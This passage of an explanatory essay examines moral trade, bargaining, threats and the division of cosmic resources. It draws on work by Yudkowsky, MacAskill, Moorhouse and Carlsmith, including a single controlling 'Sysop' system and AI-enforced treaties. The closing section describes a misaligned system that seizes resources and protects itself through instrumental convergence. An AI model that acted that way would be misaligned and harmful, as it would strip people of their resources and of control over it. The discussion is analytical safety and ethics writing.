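| *r* | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| *r*² | about 7,071 | 5,000 |

With linear utility, the gamble is half a unit better than the deal, because the loser's one unit brings the total without a deal to 10,001. The last row describes someone who values each additional unit of resources more than the last. Tomasik's example is a person who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size, and would therefore rather gamble on getting all the matter in the universe than accept half of it. He thinks such people are rare.

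These figures assume that the contest uses up no resources. If it destroyed a tenth of the winner's resources, the gamble would be worth only about 4,500 units to someone with linear values, who would then prefer the deal.

The two sides have to make this kind of deal before the outcome. Once one side has won its 10,000 units, sharing them would only make it worse off, and the loser has little to offer in return. The room for a deal starts to shrink well before then, as one side becomes more likely to win. The table shows the least each side would accept if utility is logarithmic, and how much of the 10,000 units would be left to bargain over.

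| A's chance of winning | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

A would accept an even split unless its chance of winning was above about 92.5 per cent, in which case it would demand more than half.

Moorhouse shows that waiting shrinks the amount left to bargain over, on average, whatever the current odds, so even a side that is already ahead can gain by settling early. For example, when A has an 80 per cent chance of winning, there are about 8,409 units to bargain over. If news is equally likely to move that chance to 70 or 90 per cent, the average afterwards is about 7,685. B could therefore offer A a large enough share to make settling now better for both. This assumes that the two sides agree on the odds and that neither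 can back out after winning.

People with linear values can still gain from other early deals, such as selling insurance to more cautious people. If two people will each own either 100 units or 10, with equal chances, the cautious one could pay the other 30 units in the good case and receive 8 in the bad one. If the other person has linear values, their average would rise from 55 units to 66. If the cautious person has logarithmic utility, the gamble would go from being worth about 32 guaranteed units to about 35.

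Even two people with linear values can gain from trade if one cares more about having resources in particular circumstances. In another of Moorhouse's examples, Ava thinks a certain moral theory has a 10 per cent chance of being right. She thinks resources would do a hundred times as much good if it is. She and Ben will each have 50 units either way. Ben promises her all 50 of his units if the theory is right, in return for 6 of hers if it isn't. His average holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units, while the good that Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040.

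The main objection to early deals is that people would make them before they had time to reflect. Clara might sign away a thousand galaxies before she understood what David could put in them. Moorhouse compares this with Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. He suggests letting people commit only a limited share of their future resources, perhaps 10 per cent, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise at the time. He still thinks allowing some early deals would be better than allowing none.

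### Threats

Suppose David wants ten planets of wilderness. If Clara pays him to stop at five, they have made a trade. If he instead says he will fill a hundred planets with suffering animals unless she gives him her galaxies, he is making a threat, because he doesn't want the extra ninety and would create them purely because she hates them.

If Clara loses one point per planet, she would be at −10 if David built what he wanted without threatening her. Paying him might lower her score by another 50 points, to −60, while refusing would leave her at −100 if he carried out the threat. She is better off paying, but much worse off than if he had never made the threat. In an ordinary trade, she would expect to be better off than if he had made no offer.

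*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Once Clara believes David, giving him what he demands is a Pareto improvement over a fallback with a hundred planets of suffering. The acceptable standard takes that fallback as given, so it doesn't distinguish extortion from an honest trade. Yudkowsky's voluntary dictator lottery had the same problem, because a few people could demand everything in return for not creating hell. To rule out such deals, people would have to compare them with what would have happened without the threat, and they may disagree about what that is.

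The line between trade and threat can blur. Ord mentions someone who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He doesn't have to threaten anyone, but the possible payment gives him a reason to cause harm. Ord doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering such deals if they saw that the deals made things worse.

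According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion works well only when three conditions are sufficiently met: the threatener has much to gain and little to lose, the victim risks far more by refusing than they could gain, and carrying out the threat hurts the victim much more than the threatener. Someone who could easily create suffering and didn't mind it would be in a strong position to extort Clara.

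If every victim paid, nobody would carry out a threat, but some victims may refuse on principle or think that the threatener is bluffing. The threatener may then go ahead so that future victims take the next threat seriously. Even a few such cases could outweigh very large gains from trade. If people use 99 per cent of all resources to create one unit of good per unit of resources, and use the other 1 per cent to carry out threats that are each a hundred times as bad, the total is

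99 × 1 − 1 × 100 = −1

so the future is slightly worse than nothing.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons why bad things might weigh this heavily. Some moral views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Others limit how much value good things can add but not how much bad things can subtract. Terrible things may also take fewer resources to create than equally good ones. The table summarises their view of whether trade would lead to a mostly great future. The middle column covers the case where people use a small but meaningful share of resources to carry out threats.

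| Moral view | Some threats carried out | No threats carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, adds good and bad together first, bad doesn't weigh much more | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, adds good and bad together first, bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded, limits good and bad separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear, bad doesn't weigh much more | Unlikely without good hybrids | Unlikely without good hybrids |
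| Linear, bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Unlikely without good hybrids |

Threats that are carried out therefore do the most damage by the standards of bounded views that would otherwise be fairly easy to satisfy. Linear views are difficult to satisfy even without threats, because hybrids are hard to find.

Threats can also do harm when nobody carries them out. People with good values may be unwilling to threaten others, and could gradually lose their resources to people who are willing. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor note that a coalition formed around shared goals might be easier to threaten with something all its members hate. They don't expect cooperation to leave the members worse off overall, but it may be a bad bargain for anyone who cares mostly about preventing suffering.

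None of these sources estimates how common threats would be. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied the question closely and there is little public writing on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They aren't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. They still think it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice.

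### Convictions that people will not trade

Some people would refuse a deal even without a threat. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they are more open to exchanging one sacred value for another. Neither side would sell its claim to the Temple Mount, but each might compromise on it in return for a concession on something else it holds sacred.

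A stronger objection is that people *should* not trade certain convictions. If Victoria thinks that eating meat is wrong, she can't agree to eat it on Sundays in return for Paul giving it up for the rest of the week, even if fewer animals would suffer. Ord accepts that nobody should agree to do something they think is forbidden, but none of his examples requires this, and Victoria only gives money to the poor in them.

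She might also worry that Paul's abstinence has no moral worth, because he doesn't care about animals. Ord replies that the animals benefit anyway, and that society already gives people selfish reasons to behave well, such as the threat of prison for murder. He adds that acting compassionately could become a habit and make Paul more compassionate, as Aristotle thought people become just by doing just things.

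These replies are less convincing when a deal asks someone to permit a wrong they might have stopped. In Tomasik's compromise, welfarists agree to leave 40 per cent of the suffering animals in place. An abolitionist would be horrified by an agreement that kept 40 per cent of slaves in slavery, and would say nobody has the right to sign away other people's freedom. Tomasik considers a farmer who still supports slavery, and says any compromise today would be more than 99 per cent against slavery because its opponents have nearly all the power. By the same reasoning, a compromise made when slaveholders were stronger would have kept far more people enslaved.

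Tomasik could answer that refusing to compromise doesn't free anyone. If the welfarists had a 50 per cent chance of losing, and their opponents would then keep every animal suffering, the expected share of animals left to suffer would be 50 per cent, compared with 40 per cent under the deal. The slaves and the animals would be better off on average if their defenders accepted such terms. This is a good argument for someone who mainly wants to reduce the number of victims, but it has less force for someone who thinks agreeing to a wrong is worse than failing to prevent it.

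The compromise also fails if Clara thinks even one suffering animal is intolerable. Removing 60 per cent of them then scores 0 for her instead of 60, while the race gives her an even chance of scoring 100. By her own values, she should refuse any compromise that leaves one such animal alive, even if David might then get everything.

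## What changes if one highly capable system controls the resources

Many of the deals described so far depend on trust. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, Clara can't inspect David's galaxies once his probes have left, and a country that has won a race has little reason to share the prize. A single system that controlled every physical resource could enforce all of these deals. Nobody has built such a system, but people have been thinking about the idea for at least 25 years.

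### The Sysop Scenario

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called control of resources by a single system the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a computer network. He expected a benevolent superintelligence to become "one underlying operating system for the Solar System", and later for all the space that humans settled. People would use matter and energy only through the Sysop, just as programs use a computer's disk and memory only through its operating system.

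Yudkowsky reached this idea by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are software and live in separate communities called polises. The polises are at peace because everyone is free, immortal and rich. Yudkowsky thought this couldn't last if attack were easier than defence, because people would keep founding polises around whatever AI they liked, and sooner or later one would be an aggressor. If defence were easier, the rulers of a polis could torture trillions of victims and no one outside could stop them.

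Under a Sysop, a single system that controls the resources, people could do what they liked with the matter they controlled. Someone who hated interference might never notice the Sysop until he tried to turn some of his matter into a laser aimed at another person's house and got an "illegal operation" error. The Sysop would also step in if anyone tried to create a mind and abuse it, even on a home computer.

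CEV would look for the wishes that people share. The Sysop would handle conflicting requests mainly by giving each person a share of the resources and stopping others from interfering with it. Yudkowsky guessed that it would offer everyone alive a six-billionth of the solar system, since the population was then roughly six billion. Counting the Sun, that is about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> kilograms each, somewhat more than the mass of the asteroid Vesta.

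He also thought it would be fair to leave the Earth to those who wanted to stay, if their share of humanity was at least as large as the Earth's share of the solar system's mass. That share is about three in a million, so 18,000 people would be enough. If only the planets count, and not the Sun, it would take about 13 million.

He also had a rule to stop fast copiers from impoverishing everyone else. The original owners keep their shares, and anyone who creates a new person must give that person a minimum living space, perhaps enough computing power to think at full speed until the end of the universe. Suppose Ben owns 1,000 times the minimum, and each year he and all his copies each make one new copy and give it half of what they have. After nine years there are 512 Bens, each with slightly less than twice the minimum, which is too little to halve again, so they must stop. Ana's share is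 untouched, and a Sysop could enforce the limit reliably.

Yudkowsky called parts of this picture "incredibly anthropomorphic" and said all of it might be fundamentally wrong. He also insisted that a friendly AI, not its programmers, should decide whether to have a Sysop, based on its basic moral aims and the facts. If it found that no single entity could be trusted with so much power, or that people who hate Sysops would suffer more than the victims of evil polises, it would set up several independent civilisations instead.

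Clara and David's disagreement would immediately test the Sysop's neutrality. If its ban on abusing minds covers animals, David can't create his wilderness even with his own share of the resources. If the ban doesn't cover them, Clara has to put up with the animals' suffering. Giving them separate shares wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about what the rule should forbid.

### Enforcement, cheap trades and an end to races

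In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a dominant country, company or world government could use AI to enforce a constitution indefinitely.

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives the AI enough power for the task, for example by designing all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
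3. It stores copies of the AI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. As the AIs in charge learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way, but each would have to verify that the other's military and police AIs would uphold it. Verifying this would require advances in reading an AI's goals from its internal workings.

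This kind of enforcement would allow many deals to succeed that would otherwise fail. Clara could rely on David's promise about his distant galaxies because his probes couldn't break it. A Sysop could also refuse to carry out threats. But guaranteed enforcement doesn't stop people from holding out when a contract would fund a shared moral good, and forcing them to contribute has the same drawback as taxing them.

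In Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect superintelligent delegates to find trades that people would never notice or that would cost too much to arrange. Eight billion people form about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs, and some good trades need more than two people. Suppose Ana owns a forest and wants a coast, Ben owns a coast and wants a mountain, and Eva owns a mountain and wants a forest. No swap between two of them would give both what they want, but all three get what they want if Ana takes Ben's coast, Ben takes Eva's mountain and Eva takes Ana's forest.

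The system would need to know what people want to suggest this, but it wouldn't need to control any resources. And some owners won't sell, however easy they are to find. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He might buy most of them, but not those that museums keep or that their owners treasure.

Control matters more for races that waste resources. In a 2025 talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith gives the example of rivals who burn resources racing to colonise the universe, although they would all prefer to go slowly. Suppose Ana and Ben are competing for 100 galaxies and could end up with these numbers.

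| | Ben goes slowly | Ben races |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes slowly | Ana 50, Ben 50 | Ana 15, Ben 65 |
| Ana races | Ana 65, Ben 15 | Ana 30, Ben 30 |

Ana and Ben each get more by racing, whatever the other does, so they both race, burning 40 galaxies and keeping 30 each. A system that held them both to the slow speed would leave each of them with 50. Carlsmith is optimistic about cases like this, because everyone wants the waste to stop and better technology should make it easier to coordinate.

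He is less optimistic about what he calls locust-like values, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for no further purpose. Good people couldn't always keep up with such rivals by copying their strategy until the competition was over. For example, a locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else, even for making paperclips, couldn't do the same without destroying the galaxy they wanted to use.

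Carlsmith says nobody can coordinate with a locust, because it doesn't want to slow down. That may be slightly too strong. A locust that cared about how much it eventually consumed, rather than how fast, might accept a guaranteed share. But if it expected to win the race for resources, the others would have to offer it nearly everything.

A Sysop, a single system that controls the resources, could let the locust, an agent that values burning resources, burn only its own share. The locust would find this unacceptable because winning the race for resources would be better by its values. Ending the race is a Pareto improvement if all the racers regret the waste, but not if one of them values it.

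Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least to restrain locusts, although he finds such control frightening. He also warns against assuming that a locust world would be worthless. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, they would be conscious.

### Limits that remain

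Better management can bring people closer to the physical limit on resources without raising that limit. In the race between Ana and Ben, for example, the system saves 40 galaxies, but there are still only 100 to divide.

However many resources a system controls, it cannot put both a third Jewish temple and the Dome of the Rock on the same spot, or place more than a tenth of people in the richest tenth. Yudkowsky hoped for the best world that the laws of physics and respect for individual rights would allow. Respect for individual rights excludes some people's favourite outcomes, including those of anyone who wants to rule over others.

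Somebody also has to choose how to divide the resources. Equal shares are simple, but they don't always bring people closest to full satisfaction. If Ana's values are satiable and Ben's are linear, a 10–90 split can nearly satisfy both, as in the earlier example. They might not reach that split by trading from equal shares, because Ana loses a little with every unit she gives up and Ben may have nothing else she wants. A system aiming for near-full satisfaction would therefore give Ana less, and once people knew this, everyone would have a reason to claim that their values were linear.

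Control by one system also changes the fallbacks. In the earlier example, Ben could seize 90 units of land by force and leave Ana with 5. Under a Sysop, nobody can seize anything, so the fallback is whatever the system does when people don't agree. If the system would give them 50 units each, Ben's fallback falls from 90 to 50 and Ana's rises from 5 to 50. The bargain would no longer reward Ben for being able to take land by force, so Rawls's objection to rewarding people for the harm they could do would not apply.

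But Ben is still strong before anyone builds the system, and he has good reason to prevent it. He might agree if the system would also make the land ten times larger and he couldn't get that any other way, since his half would then be 500 units. Without that kind of gain, the others would have to impose the system on him. Everyone can find an allocation acceptable once the system exists, even if some of them objected to building it.

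### Who sets the system's aims

If the system's default determines who gets which resources, people will fight over what that default should be. In his 2004 essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky made it a goal to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", the procedure that the first superintelligence follows.

The motive to race depends on how much better it is to win than to lose. Suppose two rivals are racing to build a system that will control 100 units of resources. If the winner takes everything, winning is worth 100 units more than losing. If both rivals would build a system that gives the winner 60 units and the loser 40, the difference is 20. If both would build one that gives each side 50, neither gets more by winning.

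Yudkowsky argues for a neutral design by imagining Dennis, a man who thinks it fair that he should own the world. Nobody else can sensibly advise the programmers to listen to Dennis's argument, because the programmers would then have to listen to everyone who wants to own the world. Yudkowsky also asks what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly feared getting it wrong. He would want them to allow that their deepest beliefs might be mistaken, so he tries to do the same. He thinks they would advise him to include the whole world, since they could never persuade him to include only Islam.

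This argument gives people a good reason to share if they admit that they could be wrong and don't know who will finish first. It gives someone who is confident on both points much less reason. Yudkowsky limits his claim to projects with enough "moral caution", and says he doesn't know whether even those would have something to fight over.

They might, because he concedes that different reasonable definitions of volition could lead to different outcomes, and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". If one team's definition would favour Clara and another's would favour David, each has a reason to help the team that favours them win. Each team would also need to verify that the other was using a neutral design, just as countries bound by a treaty need to verify each other's compliance.

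### Would an aligned system police people's values?

Price and Vold, two Cambridge philosophers, doubt that people would enjoy living under a system morally better than they are. They observe that humans do terrible things to each other and to animals. A powerful AI that behaved as we do would make this worse, so we should want it to behave better. We couldn't safely teach it to ignore the suffering of strangers, because even our own group couldn't trust an AI that had learned that some suffering doesn't matter.

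A highly capable system that controlled the resources might discourage lapses we take for granted, such as favouring our own group. Price and Vold ask whether we want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", whose keepers are so skilful that we don't notice the fences. They accept that losing the freedom to behave badly is often progress, as when societies banned slavery, child labour in factories and smoking in restaurants. The problem already exists on a smaller scale. An AI that allocated health care might be fairer and more efficient than people, but senior doctors would lose some discretion.

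The Sysop is much less intrusive than this, because it restricts what people do and not what they want. Ben may love his own family more than strangers and leave them everything he owns. A racist may still despise his neighbours, but he can't attack them. Still, a list of forbidden acts expresses a moral view, and the Sysop comes closer to Price and Vold's zoo as the list grows.

Some proposals would restrict values directly. Carlsmith considers forbidding people to create agents with locust-like values, so that locusts don't win. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. When an audience member pointed out that the first such agents would be only partly locust-like, Carlsmith replied that the same reasoning applies to any drift towards valuing power for its own sake. Somebody would then have to decide how much ambition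 a new mind may have, and some people alive today would presumably exceed that limit.

A ruler could also create minds to suit himself. MacAskill points out that a dictator who can design the next generation doesn't need to watch his citizens, because he can make them want to live under him. If he also replaced everyone else with people chosen to fit his allocation, his regime could achieve full satisfaction, since every person in it would have the outcome they ranked highest. None of the three standards means much unless we settle whose values count before anyone can redesign those values.

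### Concentrated power and permanent mistakes

If one person controls the system and everything in it, the others have little to offer in trade, so MacAskill counts the loss of moral trade among the harms of any dictatorship. He also thinks the people most likely to become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how AI could concentrate power. Automation would reduce the value of human labour, and a small group with a huge AI workforce could do things that used to require many people's cooperation. The group could then use that workforce to seize power over existing institutions.

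Putting the system under democratic control would reduce this danger, but a majority could still ban what a minority values most. Suppose ten people in a hundred follow a practice that the other 90 mildly dislike. Each of the ten would give up 20 units of land to keep it, and each of the 90 would tolerate it in return for one unit. The practice would lose a vote by 90 to 10. If they could trade instead, the ten could each give up ten units for the 90 to share, and everyone would be better off than under a ban. A minority today can sometimes move to a country with different laws, but it couldn't do so if one system enforced the ban everywhere.

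Mistakes could also last much longer. In the past, regimes changed because rulers died, citizens rebelled, rivals invaded or new technology destabilized them. MacAskill expects advanced AI to weaken all of these causes of change. For example, if Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

A regime might be able to secure permanent power in stages. It could make itself secure for ten years, use that time to become secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on, doubling the period each time. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each step had a 10 per cent chance of failing, the regime would have about a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 steps, which would span more than ten million years. MacAskill isn't confident that anyone will gain this kind of control, and he notes that a dictator might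 reflect on his values or give up power. But he considers it fairly likely that very extensive control over the future will become possible this century.

One safeguard is to let people change the rules. Yudkowsky intended CEV to replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated volitions rejected it, and to change course early if it predicted that people would later be horrified. But rules that are easy to change give weaker guarantees. For example, Clara might give David a thousand galaxies in return for a permanent ban on animal suffering in his territory. If a later vote can lift the ban, she may lose the protection she gave up the galaxies to get. If nobody can lift it, neither of them can escape the deal even if they come to see it as a mistake. A ban lasting a million years would only be a compromise between these two risks.

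### One system or a balance of powers

Having several independent powers keep one another in check would reduce some of these dangers but increase others. Suppose that 1 per cent of possible rulers share Clara's values and another 1 per cent would attack everyone else.

| Independent powers | Chance that at least one shares Clara's values | Chance that at least one is an aggressor |
|---|---|---|
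| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Having a hundred powers of about equal size is good for Clara if defence is easier than attack. She may well have an ally that controls a hundredth of the resources and can trade with the other powers, though it can't stop David's animals from suffering if he won't make a deal. If attack is easier, a single aggressor could take everything. Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that war in space would favour the defender, and he seems surprised at their confidence.

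Great powers have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. In Forethought's essay on early agreements, where Moorhouse imagined the United States and China agreeing to share future resources, he also considers how they might hold each other to such a deal. They could grow at the same rate, watch each other closely and retaliate against small violations. Suppose cooperation is worth one point a year to each side, while breaking the deal brings five points in the first year and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is then at least as good for anyone who values each year at 80 per cent or more of the year before it, because

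1 + 0.8 + 0.8<sup>2</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

Patience doesn't help sustain a deal if one violation can be decisive. If breaking the deal once brings two points every year for ever, a patient country has even more to gain from breaking it. Moorhouse notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons so that both sides would stay vulnerable. He worries that a country might be able to build a decisive technology in secret.

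The two sides could instead agree on terms for 20 years and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign. But if one side has become much stronger by the time they renegotiate, it will demand better terms, so both may race to become stronger before then.

AI could also make promises more credible. Each country could put an AI in charge of retaliating against violations, or even of damaging the country itself if its own leaders broke the deal. Each would still have to check that the other's AI would do what its owners claimed.

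The two countries could also build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military run by AI systems bound to uphold the treaty. In the past, everyone would have tried to capture a world police force that strong. Moorhouse thinks an AI enforcer could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, because both sides would have designed it.

A joint enforcer would be a limited kind of Sysop. It would have enough force to uphold one agreement, but each side would still own its resources and decide how to use them. Both countries would negotiate the enforcer's rules while they could still refuse, so neither would have to accept terms worse than having no deal. This makes a joint enforcer easier to justify to both countries than a system one side imposes, though people in other countries might have no say. Moorhouse is "fairly unsure" that a deal with such high stakes could work, but more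 hopeful than not. He adds that leaders might find these methods too strange and untested to trust.

A balance between states doesn't guarantee that they treat their own people well. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025) reports an argument by Morgan MacInnes and Allan Dafoe that competition sometimes forces states to treat their citizens badly. Liam Patell replied with a model in which two states can reach an equilibrium that maintains their citizens' welfare. One of the organisers concluded that nobody had yet described an especially plausible future in which very advanced AI exists and human interests are respected, and that the best plan is still to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

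### A system with aims of its own

So far the system has served aims that people gave it, but its builders might fail to give it the aims they intended. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky warned that an AI trained with pictures of smiling people might fill the solar system with tiny molecular smiley faces. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, unless their designers prevented it, advanced systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, because both help with most goals. Nick Bostrom later developed this idea under the name "instrumental convergence". An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could take Ana's and Ben's land without any ill will toward them.

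A highly capable system that controlled the resources would be another claimant, but one with all the power. It might also have linear values, meaning it would value each additional unit of resources as much as the last. If people had no agreement with it, they would get only what it left them. Leaving them the Milky Way would take a tiny share of its resources, but if it needed nothing from them, even that small loss would be a reason to refuse. People would have to make a deal while they still had something to offer, and find a way to hold the system to it afterwards.
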